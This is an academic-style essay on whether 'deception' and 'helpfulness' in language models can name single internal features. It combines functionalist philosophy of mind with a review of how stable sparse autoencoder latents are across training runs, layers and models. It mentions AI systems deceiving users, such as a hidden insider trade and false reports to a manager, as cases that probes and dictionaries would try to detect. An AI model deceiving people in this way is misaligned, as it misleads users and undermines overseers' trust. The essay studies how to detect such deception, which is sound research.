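Helpfulness is harder to define this way, because people call many things helpful that have no mental states, such as a handrail or a train timetable. The word has a narrower sense for chatbots. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, asks for information it needs, and redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. We can derive a role for a state $H$ from this description. A request causes $H$, $H$ varies with what the user is trying to achieve, and $H$ leads to outputs that further that aim. When the user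 corrects a misreading, $H$ changes and so do the outputs.

A model that misreads a question but happens to give a useful answer fills only part of the role of helpfulness. Filling the whole role may take most of what an ordinary chatbot has learned, including how to read requests and everything it knows about the topics people ask about. Even before anyone has run an experiment, helpfulness therefore looks like a poorer candidate than deception for a single internal feature.

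### Role and realizer

The formula for deception leaves open whether the word names a role or the property that fills it. Block illustrates the choice with sleeping pills. Phenobarbital and diazepam are different molecules that both cause sleep. A pill is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep. Block calls being dormitive a second-order property, because it consists in having another property that meets a condition. The pill's chemical structure is the first-order property that meets the condition.

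On the role reading, "deception" refers to the second-order property of being in some state that plays the role of $D$. Gemma and Llama both have that property when they deceive, even if different states play that role in each. On the realizer reading, the word refers to the state that plays the role in the system under discussion, which may be $F_G$ in Gemma and $F_L$ in Llama. If the two states differ, only the role reading gives the word the same referent in both models.

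If the term refers to a role, it doesn't refer to a direction. Whether a model has the role property depends on what produces an activation and what later layers do with it, while how far the activation lies along a direction doesn't depend on later layers. A direction could be a reliable sign of the property in one model, and a probe could then detect the property, but we can't establish that the role is filled by doing arithmetic on the activation alone.

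Block also uses the sleeping pills to answer Kim's proposal that the role property is just a list of realizers. On that proposal, to be dormitive is to be phenobarbital, or diazepam, or something else. But "something else" has to mean some other property that causes sleep, so the last entry on the list is defined by the role itself.

Lewis, who developed the most exact method for defining words by roles, preferred the realizer reading. In 1970 he distinguished the role property from what a word names, and in 1994 he agreed that everyone in pain shares the role property but denied that "pain" refers to it. He would therefore probably have given "deception" a different referent in each kind of model.

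His version also sets a high standard of evidence. Lewis argued that scientists deduce that a mental state is a brain state, whereas philosophers had often described this identification as a choice made for the sake of simplicity. If "pain" means the state that fills a certain role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state fills it and nothing else does, it follows that pain is that neural state. One of his 1970 examples is a theory that posits unknown hormones. To identify a hormone with a particular substance, biochemists need to know something like the fact that a certain gland secretes nothing else. For Llama, a researcher would have to show that $F_L$ fills the role of $D$ and that no other mechanism in the model does.

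On Lewis's account, a word has no clear referent if two mechanisms fit the platitudes that define it. Suppose that the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. In 1972, Lewis thought that "X" would then name nobody. By that rule, if Llama had one mechanism for false statements and another for misleading omissions, and both fitted the platitudes about deception, "deception" in Llama would name nothing. By 1994, Lewis leaned towards calling such a word ambiguous.

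*How to Define Theoretical Terms* offers a test of the stricter rule, which is whether people who learn that a theory has several realizations call the theory false. Lewis conceded that his account would be wrong if they called the theory true. People who learned that Llama misleads them through two mechanisms would hardly decide that they had been wrong about what deception is. They would say that Llama deceives in two ways, as the role reading predicts.

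One attraction of the realizer reading applies to pain but not to deception. Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain for unusual reasons and reacts to it in unusual ways, so that his state does not play the pain role in him. Lewis counted him as in pain because he has the state that plays that role in the appropriate population. In the blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Eric Schwitzgebel lists the four criteria for choosing that population. The population should be us, since "pain" is our word, it should include the individual, the individual should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind such as a species. Schwitzgebel objects that whether somebody is in pain would then depend on facts about other people.

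Suppose further training rewires a copy of Llama so that $F_L$ is active whenever it writes in rhyme and never leads to anything misleading. If the appropriate population is all copies of Llama, this copy is deceiving someone every time it rhymes, which is clearly wrong. Pain might still feel the same without its usual causes and effects, but the word "deception" describes only causes and effects.

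A looser description can sometimes give the realizer reading a common referent. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes two calculators that keep the carried number in a register when they add a column. A switch selects the register, and it is set differently in each machine. Lewis recommends saying that in both machines the role belongs to a state of whichever register the switch selects, rather than to a state of register A in one and a state of register B in the other. Two language models might likewise carry a deception signal in different directions and pass it to the same kind of later step. "The signal that this step reads" would then describe one realizer in both, although that realizer wouldn't be a particular direction. This depends on the models having a common design around the signal, which we can't assume.

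### Moral terms

People also use "deception" and "helpfulness" to evaluate, so theories of moral words bear on them directly. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit applied Lewis's method to morality in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995). They started from platitudes that connect a word like "right" with ordinary facts (torturing someone for fun is not right), with other moral words such as "fair" and "duty", and with motivation (people who judge an act right are usually inclined to do it). They then replaced every moral word in these platitudes with a variable. On their account, rightness is whatever fills the place of "right" in the resulting network.

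This reply again raises the choice between role and realizer. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson chose the realizer because he wanted rightness to be what makes acts right.

Richard Boyd and David Brink came closer to the role reading in another way. They hold that natural facts constitute moral properties without being identical to them. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), Brink compared this to a table, which consists of particles but could lose some of them and still exist, so it is not identical to them. Similarly, an injustice consists of certain social and psychological facts, but other facts could also have constituted an injustice. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd described goodness as a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation. These tend to occur together because each supports the others, and no single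 one is essential.

On such a view, a deceptive answer from Llama consists of particular activations with their causes and effects, but "deception" is not a name for those activations. Boyd's clusters also raise a question that the role reading leaves out, which is whether deceptive behaviors occur together for a reason. Models that deceive may conceal facts, deny doing so when asked, and give reasons that differ from what led to their answers. If these behaviors tend to occur together in many models, and something explains why, "deception" would be a natural grouping even without a single feature behind it. If the combination varies from model to model, the word would group behavior that has little in common beyond its effect on users.

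Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes a related claim about moral capacities. Lu proposes attributing an ethics of its own to an AI system if it has integrated capacities for moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection. Lu defines each capacity by its function. Because functional descriptions are multiply realizable, neural processes or an algorithm could provide such a capacity, and this would not imply that humans and machines share any inner experience. The proposal is conditional and methodological, and Lu holds that current language models lack these capacities.

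Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection to Boyd's theory in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). Boyd held that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates how people use it. Horgan and Timmons supposed that on Earth this property fits a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours, it fits a theory of duties that hold whatever the consequences. People on both planets use "right" to decide what to do and to criticize one another. On Boyd's account, the word refers to a different property on each planet, so an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argued about whether an act was right would not be disagreeing, even though they seem to be. Horgan and Timmons later made the same objection to Jackson's functionalism.

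The same problem arises for "helpful." One company might train its raters to call an answer helpful when it does what the user asked, and another when it leaves the user better off. The companies might then disagree about whether an assistant that writes a student's whole essay is helpful. If each company uses the word for a role fixed by its own practice, both are right and they have no real disagreement, yet they seem to have one.

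David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offer a reply in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). People can have a real disagreement without meaning the same thing by a word, because they may be disputing how to use it. The companies would be arguing over which role assistants should fill, and so which role should get the approval that "helpful" carries. This seems right to me for the essay case, but it keeps the role reading by giving up the claim that "helpful" has the same referent for everyone who uses it.

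This problem affects "deception" less. Two communities could disagree completely about when deception is permissible and still agree on which acts are deceptive, because the word mostly means causing a false belief on purpose.

### Whether a role can cause anything

Lewis rejected the role reading mainly because pain causes things. Pain makes people wince, and in humans some neural state already causes the wincing. If the role property caused it too, we would be counting causes twice. Lewis compares this to explaining why a piece of meat cooked by saying that it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when it was the frying that cooked it. Likewise, if $F_L$ leads Llama to write a false report, the property of having some state that fills the deception role does not seem to be a further cause of the report.

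Jackson and Pettit replied to this in *Program Explanation* (1990). When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, a particular molecule breaks a particular bond. The water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will have enough energy to do this, though the temperature does not itself push on the glass. Citing the temperature shows that the glass would have cracked even if that molecule had been elsewhere, which an account of the one molecule leaves out. Citing deception can be informative in the same way, because it implies that Llama would probably have found another way to mislead the manager if its first false report had failed.

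An explanation that cites a role can still be empty. Someone who says that a pill causes sleep because it is dormitive has only repeated that it causes sleep. "The model misled the user because it was in a state that misleads users" is empty in the same way. The role of deception avoids this problem because it includes more than misleading the user. If $D$ is causing the false statements, they should stop when the user's false belief no longer serves the model's goal, whereas a model that is merely mistaken should keep repeating them.

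Even if the term refers to a role, engineers still have to work with the realizers, because they can't add a role to a model's activations or subtract one. To stop Llama from deceiving, they have to find what fills the role in Llama. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a candidate fills the role. This method compares a network's computation with a simpler causal description, although critics argue that without limits on the comparison, almost any network can be made to fit the description.

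### Hearers and users outside the model

Suppose a model tells three users that a museum is open on Mondays, while something in the model represents the museum as closed. The first user believes the answer and makes a wasted trip, because the museum is closed. The second user gets the answer after the museum has started opening on Mondays without the model knowing, so the answer is true. The third user doesn't believe it. The activations can be identical in all three conversations, but the model has deceived only the first user.

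Deception requires a hearer with a false belief, so no internal feature could be active exactly when a model deceives someone. This refutes the literal identity claim without relying on any difference between models. It also affects the role reading, because a model alone cannot fill a role that includes a hearer's false belief.

A defender of either reading can weaken the claim from deception to attempted deception. Lewis shows how to describe the attempt without assuming anything about the surroundings. When you kick a ball to a teammate, your leg moves in a way that would send a suitably placed ball within reach of a suitably placed teammate. Lewis points out that this description would be true even if there were no ball. Similarly, a user who trusted the museum answer and knew nothing else would come to believe that the museum is open on Mondays. That is true in all of the conversations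 and would be true in a safety test with no real user. The state $D$ in the definition above is an attempt in this sense, and an attempt is the most that a probe or latent could detect from the model's activations alone.

Even the attempt depends on more than one activation. Lewis argued that a kind of mental content can depend on what a person's brain states typically cause without depending on what the person has encountered in the world. If someone copied Llama's activation into a network whose later layers didn't use it, that network would not be attempting anything, even though the activation would be the same.

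Defining the role by what a model attempts works less well for helpfulness. We could define attempted helpfulness as producing outputs that would further the aims a user has revealed. But people care about the result, and an assistant that sincerely tries but always gives wrong answers is not helpful. Developers would still want to fix a model that keeps trying to deceive its users, even if it never succeeds. A role defined by what happens inside the model therefore captures much of what worries people about deception, but much less of what they value in helpfulness.

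### Disputed platitudes

Lewis's procedure starts from what everyone knows, but people disagree about deception. Mahon's survey covers disputes over whether a person can deceive someone unintentionally and whether letting someone keep a false belief by staying silent counts as deception. AI researchers also disagree. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They apply this definition to patterns of behavior and do not require an intention.

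The two AI definitions can give different results for the flattering model of the last section, whose separate habits together keep users believing something false. "Deception" therefore has two candidate referents even before anyone looks inside the model. By Park and colleagues' definition, the model deceives users if this pattern regularly serves to keep them using the product. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires the model to pass the test for intention. Suppose that users would hold the false belief even without the flattery, but would leave if the flattery stopped. Then the model does not flatter them in order to cause the false belief, so it does not deceive them by Ward and colleagues' definition.

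Lewis requires a state to satisfy only most of the platitudes, so a dispute over one or two need not matter. How closely a state must fit the role to deserve the name may be vague, and Lewis thought there was no fact about whether the old chemical term "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing. Jackson proposed using the theory that people would reach after criticizing and improving their present moral opinions. That would settle the disputes if people converged, but nothing guarantees that they would, especially about "helpful".

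Research on models could also change the platitudes. Lewis left open whether a word keeps the meaning it had when people introduced it or takes its meaning from the latest version of the theory. He thought either answer was defensible but had drawbacks.

For research, it seems better to name each role that matters, such as "intentional deception" and "systematic misleading", than to keep looking for the one correct role. If these terms refer to roles, each would have the same referent in every model. Developers could then test a model for both, and the hidden insider trade would still count as deception under every definition discussed here.

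## What changes when the dictionary is retrained

Researchers often look for whatever fills the role of deception in a model by searching a dictionary for a latent with a suitable label. But each dictionary comes from one training run, so a latent in it may depend as much on the run as on the model. Researchers test this by training a second SAE on the same layer of the same model, changing only the seed, the width (the number of latents) or the amount of data.

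### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The algorithm is a standard method for problems such as assigning workers to jobs, and it finds the best pairing without trying every one.

Suppose the first dictionary has latents A and B, the second has C and D, and their cosines are these:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
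| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is most similar to C, but pairing them leaves B with D, for a total similarity of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.6, and both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. A simpler rule matches each latent in the first dictionary to its closest latent in the second, so it matches both A and B to C. A stricter rule matches only mutual nearest neighbors, latents that are each other's closest, so it pairs only A and C.

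The first two rules hardly differ on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches with either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the sets of latents matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%. Requiring the encoder directions to match too, as Paulo and Belrose do, makes more difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both this stricter count and a looser one based on decoders alone.

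At a cosine threshold of 0.7, two latents can count as the same feature even though their directions differ by about 46 degrees. The threshold is not entirely arbitrary, because the cosines that Paulo and Belrose measured fall into two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs, with fewer in between. Still, Leask and colleagues used different thresholds for different models, 0.7 when comparing GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes and 0.4 for Gemma 2.

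A match at a cosine of 0.7 is at best evidence that two latents pick out the same feature, and can't be treated as identity. In a plane, a latent that points east matches one that points northeast (cosine 0.71), and the northeast latent matches one that points north. If each match were an identity, the east and north latents would have to be the same feature, even though they are perpendicular.

### How many latents reappear

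Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and 30% of the latents in one had a match in the other. For SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, 42% had a match. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents might have no match however many SAEs are trained.

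Most of these were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest latent values for each activation and set the rest to zero. Matches became rarer when Paulo and Belrose increased *k* or the number of latents, and more common when they trained for longer. An older type, the ReLU SAE, has no fixed limit on the number of nonzero latents, but its training penalizes large latent values. ReLU SAEs gave more consistent dictionaries, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared.

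Two runs are too few to estimate how often each latent would reappear, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries, but few latents were near that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

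Removing stable latents also damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction of an activation and put the result back into the model. Unstable latents are active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%).

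In one control, the team trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some latents still scored high on how well their descriptions predicted their activations, but few of them reappeared in other runs. A readable label such as "deception and betrayal" is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries from three seeds on the still smaller Pythia 70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. With 64 latents active at a time, 64% were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents in the 256 setting had stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Like Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov's team, Lim and colleagues used the same text in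 the same order for every run. They think this probably made the dictionaries easier to match, so runs that also differed in the order of the data might agree less.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed the strict test of Paulo and Belrose was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% after 5 million tokens to 47% after 50 million.

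Other measures barely changed. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and its best single latent for a given concept predicted that concept about as accurately. Two teams using different dictionaries to look for deception could therefore each find a latent that predicts deceptive answers well, and the two latents might have nothing else in common.

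### Why the figures differ

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report the lowest figures in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a study of how a dictionary changes when a model is pruned, meaning some of its weights are set to zero. They first compared SAEs that differed only in their seed and found that 1.1 to 3.9% of latents matched.

| Study | Model | What changed | What counted as a match | Result |
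|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | seed | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | seed | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | seed | closest decoder direction, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | seed | closest decoder direction, in both other runs | 64% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | data (50 million or 500 million tokens) | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 29% |
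| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B | seed | mutual nearest neighbors, decoder | 1.1–3.9% |

Differences in the matching rule explain some of this spread, and differences in width, *k* and model explain more. The gap between the pruning study and the others probably has another cause. Borobia and colleagues say they would expect low rates from dictionaries as large as theirs, but theirs had between 9,216 and 18,432 latents, with 64 active at a time, which is close to the setup in which Gerasimov and colleagues found 75%. The clearest difference is that Gerasimov's team trained each SAE on a billion tokens, while Borobia's team used 1.5 million, repeated many times. Lim and colleagues also saw a large effect of training data. Among the latents they could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

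When SAEs are trained on little data, a shared seed can make two dictionaries look more alike than they should. Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries for a model and a lightly pruned version of it, and 50 to 80% of the latents matched. That is many times the match rate between dictionaries trained on one model from different seeds. They take this to show that their pruning results reflect the models rather than chance, but at face value it would also mean that two different models share more features than one model shares with itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from seed 0, a simpler explanation is that many latents stayed close to their common starting points. This could also explain their most surprising result, that rarely active latents survived pruning best, since training mostly adjusts a latent when it is active.

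The same problem may affect the study by Ghosh and colleagues. In two of the three matched latents they print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random seed. If they did, changing the seed as well would probably have lowered the match rates further.

### One space with different axes

A latent can fail to reappear even when both dictionaries describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose that three dimensions matter, and that run 1 learns the three axes, $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$. Run 2 learns

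$$v_1 = \frac{(2,2,-1)}{3}, \quad v_2 = \frac{(-1,2,2)}{3}, \quad v_3 = \frac{(2,-1,2)}{3}$$

These also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between an axis and a new direction is one of that direction's entries, so every cosine is either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual rule the two dictionaries have no directions in common.

Yet both sets span the same space. Take the activation $(3,3,0)$:

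$$(3,3,0) = 3e_1 + 3e_2 = 4v_1 + v_2 + v_3$$

Anyone who has run 2's dictionary can work out how strongly run 1's first latent is present, because $e_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}v_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}v_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}v_3$. The reading along $e_1$ is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 4 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = 3$$

which is correct. If $e_1$ were the direction for deception, run 2 would have no deception latent, although its three latents together would carry all the same information.

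The example allows negative coefficients, which an SAE can't have. Since $e_1$ contains a negative amount of $v_2$, an SAE with only run 2's latents could not rebuild $e_1$ exactly. Training also favors sparsity. Run 1 needs two latents for this activation and run 2 needs three, so if most activations were like this one, training would favor run 1's latents. If the activations were spread evenly in all directions, neither set would have an advantage and the seed could determine which one is learned.

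Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They took the unstable latents from one run and found the main dimensions along which their directions vary. The same dimensions described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well, though few of the individual latents had a match there. The team then reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were scattered through the space and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many combinations of 20 directions can produce the same point in a plane, so the data don't determine which combination an SAE should learn.

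Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The region that the unstable latents share is also large. By their measure, it takes up about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. In the smallest GPT-2, that would be about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A region that large, shared by latents for punctuation, fragments of words and much else, can't be what any one word refers to.

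A shared region might also produce matches by accident. If a region is crowded with latents, a new run is likely to put some latent within 46 degrees of any given one, whether or not the two represent the same thing. Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbors in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear. But a stable latent and its match in another run were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the second-closest latent was almost zero. So matched latents seem to represent the same thing, at least in these small models. This is compatible with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, which concern latents that have no match.

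### Wider dictionaries

Widening the dictionary raises a different problem, which researchers call splitting. One latent may divide into several more specific ones, as with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one Gemma 2 dictionary has one latent for words that start with a lowercase L and another for words that start with an uppercase L. They consider this kind of split fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and use together.

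Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma 2 dictionary, latent 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It is active on most of them, but not on "short", which has its own latent, 1085, that encodes the first letter instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085, that latent no longer had much effect on whether the model could name the first letter of "short".

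This happens because training rewards an SAE for using few latents. Let $g$ be a general direction and $s$ a specific one that never occurs without it. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both active to rebuild the activation $g + s$, but a dictionary whose second latent is $g + s$ needs only that one, provided the general latent is inactive. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training error in this situation. They found it in every SAE they tested on language models, and changing the width or sparsity did not get rid of it.

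They mention deceptive behavior as a case where this would matter. For example, a dictionary with a latent for financial lies might also have a general deception latent that is inactive whenever the lie is about money. Absorption is one possible reason why latent 14971 was inactive during most of the lies that DeLeeuw and colleagues recorded, but nobody has tested this. Comparing decoders can also miss absorption, because the general latent's decoder direction is $g$ with or without it. Two dictionaries can therefore match perfectly on that latent even if it is active on different texts in each.

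Leask and colleagues showed that small dictionaries also miss information. They added latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768. Some reduced the reconstruction error, which means that they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already had similar latents and the same information was now counted twice. The latents that helped usually had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary with a similarity above 0.7.

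Their second experiment tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are basic units. They trained another SAE on the dictionary's decoder directions to see whether each was a sum of a few simpler ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Sparsity again explains why such compounds form. A dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each colored shape. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. A very wide dictionary might similarly contain latents for lying doctors, lying politicians and lying chatbots, but none for lying in general.

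Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to lead to a canonical set of units, and that researchers should choose the width that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. If the choice of width depends on the task, the number of deception latents in a model's dictionary, which could be zero, also depends on the task.

### Whether dictionaries could be made consistent

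Ghosh and colleagues set out four conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it would end up with the same latents, given enough data:

1. Both runs have the same aim, with the same kind of SAE, the same penalties and the same mix of text.
2. The average error on the sample approaches the average error on all text as the sample grows.
3. Training finds the settings with the lowest error, or comes ever closer to them.
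4. All the settings with the lowest error contain the same latents, apart from their order.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet, and the dispute is about the other two. If only the third fails, one dictionary is best but current training misses it. If the fourth fails, several dictionaries are equally good, and better training would not single one out. Paulo and Belrose blame a failure of the third condition, since training can get stuck in many different local minima of the error. The fourth condition fails in the artificial plane of Gerasimov and colleagues. In their GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

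Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency is achievable and that the field should make it a priority. They rely on a theorem about sparse sums. Suppose every activation is the sum of at most $k$ directions from some dictionary, and no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions give the same activation. Then, if the data contain enough different combinations, any other dictionary of the same size that meets these conditions must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards meeting these conditions.

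They tested this on artificial data with 16 true directions, three of them active at a time. The average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for ordinary SAEs. But they gave the TopK SAE both the number of directions and the number active at a time. Nobody knows either number for a real language model, and the theorem's other conditions may not hold there either. The 64-latent SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variation in GPT-2's activations unexplained, so the sums were not exact. And if a model has many features in one plane, different combinations of them can give the same activation, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

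For real language models, Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 with TopK SAEs. This is the average cosine over all matched pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure. The average would be 0.80 if 60% of pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of only 0.5. In the example with three axes, it is 0.67 even though no pair passes the threshold. Lim and colleagues report both kinds of figure for Pythia 70M. The average for the closest matches is 0.79, and 64% of latents are stable. So Song and colleagues may have found about as much consistency as others did and described it more favorably.

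Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues favor TopK, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU SAEs more stable on real models. With about 60 latents active on GPT-2, 81% of ReLU latents were stable and almost none were unstable, compared with 52% stable and 10% unstable for TopK. However, the ReLU dictionary explained 83% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for TopK. The results on real models seem the better guide, since TopK's advantage in the artificial data depended on knowing the right numbers in advance.

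Other researchers design their methods to make dictionaries more consistent across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe archetypal SAEs as tying each direction to typical examples in the data, which makes the directions depend less on the random seed. Song and colleagues warn that this restriction may limit what the dictionary can represent. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

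Methods like these would make findings easier to repeat, but consistency alone doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own units. An SAE with directions fixed in advance would produce the same dictionary every time and reveal nothing about the model. Song and colleagues treat consistency as something to establish before asking whether a dictionary is complete or whether its units are basic.

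### Latents and subspaces as referents

None of these studies followed a deception or helpfulness latent from one run to the next, and their general results don't show what would happen to one. A deception latent would presumably respond to a theme rather than a string of letters, as stable latents more often do. But the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet came from dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, and overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. Researchers could test any particular latent by training a few more SAEs on the same layer with new seeds. They can't use the GemmaScope collection for this, because all its SAEs started from the same seed.

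If latent 14971 were missing from most other runs, it would be very hard to argue that "deception" refers to it. Gemma's answers were deceptive or honest before anyone trained an SAE, and they would have been the same if the SAE had started from different random numbers, so those numbers can't determine what the word refers to in Gemma. Even a latent that reappeared in every run would not be what the word refers to, because each run would have its own copy. A better candidate would be whatever the copies have in common, such as a direction in Gemma's activations.

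The identity claim could also be true even if no latent reappears. "Deception" might refer to a subspace of a model's activations, a small group of dimensions that each dictionary divides up differently. In the example with three axes, the two runs have no latents in common, but their latents span the same space. The experiments with seeds, widths and data don't provide evidence against this version of the claim.

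Nobody has yet identified a subspace for deception that is small enough to exclude related subjects, such as secrecy and fiction, and that reappears whenever researchers retrain the dictionary. The subspace would also need to have the right effect on the model's output, which similar directions don't guarantee. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends counting separately how many matched pairs of features have the same effect on the output. Each comparison of seeds involves only one model, so it can't show whether a subspace for deception in Gemma has a counterpart in Llama.

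## Comparisons between layers and between models

Retraining a dictionary doesn't change a model's activations, but different layers and different models have different activations. A mismatch between layers or models may therefore come from the models themselves rather than from the dictionaries. This makes these comparisons more directly relevant to whether "deception" can refer to one feature.

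### How far a direction turns with depth

Researchers can compare directions from two layers of one model because every layer works on the same running list of numbers, the residual stream. A layer doesn't replace the activation it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

$$a_{\ell+1} = a_\ell + f_\ell(a_\ell)$$

If layer 5 writes something along a direction and no later layer changes it, it still lies along that direction at layer 25. The cosine between a direction at layer 5 and one at layer 25 therefore has a clear meaning.

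In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) measured how much a direction for self-harm changes across a model's layers. They gave four small chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families two collections of online posts, some about self-harm and some not. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on the other posts from the average on the self-harm posts. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.76 to 0.92 for neighboring layers, depending on the model and the posts, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model.

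The early and late directions are still related, although the paper calls them nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) and concludes that an early direction doesn't transfer to late layers. In spaces of this size, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A rough calculation also suggests that part of the direction persists across layers. In the smallest model, which has 28 layers, neighboring directions had an average cosine of 0.894 on one set of posts. If each layer turned the direction towards a new random one, the cosine would shrink by that factor at every step. After 19 layers, the typical distance between the first and last thirds, it would be about $0.894^{19} \approx 0.12$, but the measured average was 0.29.

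Which layer represents a concept most clearly depends on how we measure clarity, so a defender of the identity claim who places the referent in the clearest layer must also choose a measure. Probes for self-harm were most accurate at or just before the last layer in all four models. But in the larger of the two Llama models, the two groups of posts in one collection were furthest apart along the subtracted direction at layer 14 of 28. Gemma had one of the best probes but the weakest separation along any single direction. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the information over many dimensions, which a probe can combine.

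Self-harm is a topic rather than a value term, so a direction for deception might rotate more or less between layers than the self-harm direction does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a deception probe trained at one layer will work at another.

### One feature or several in sequence

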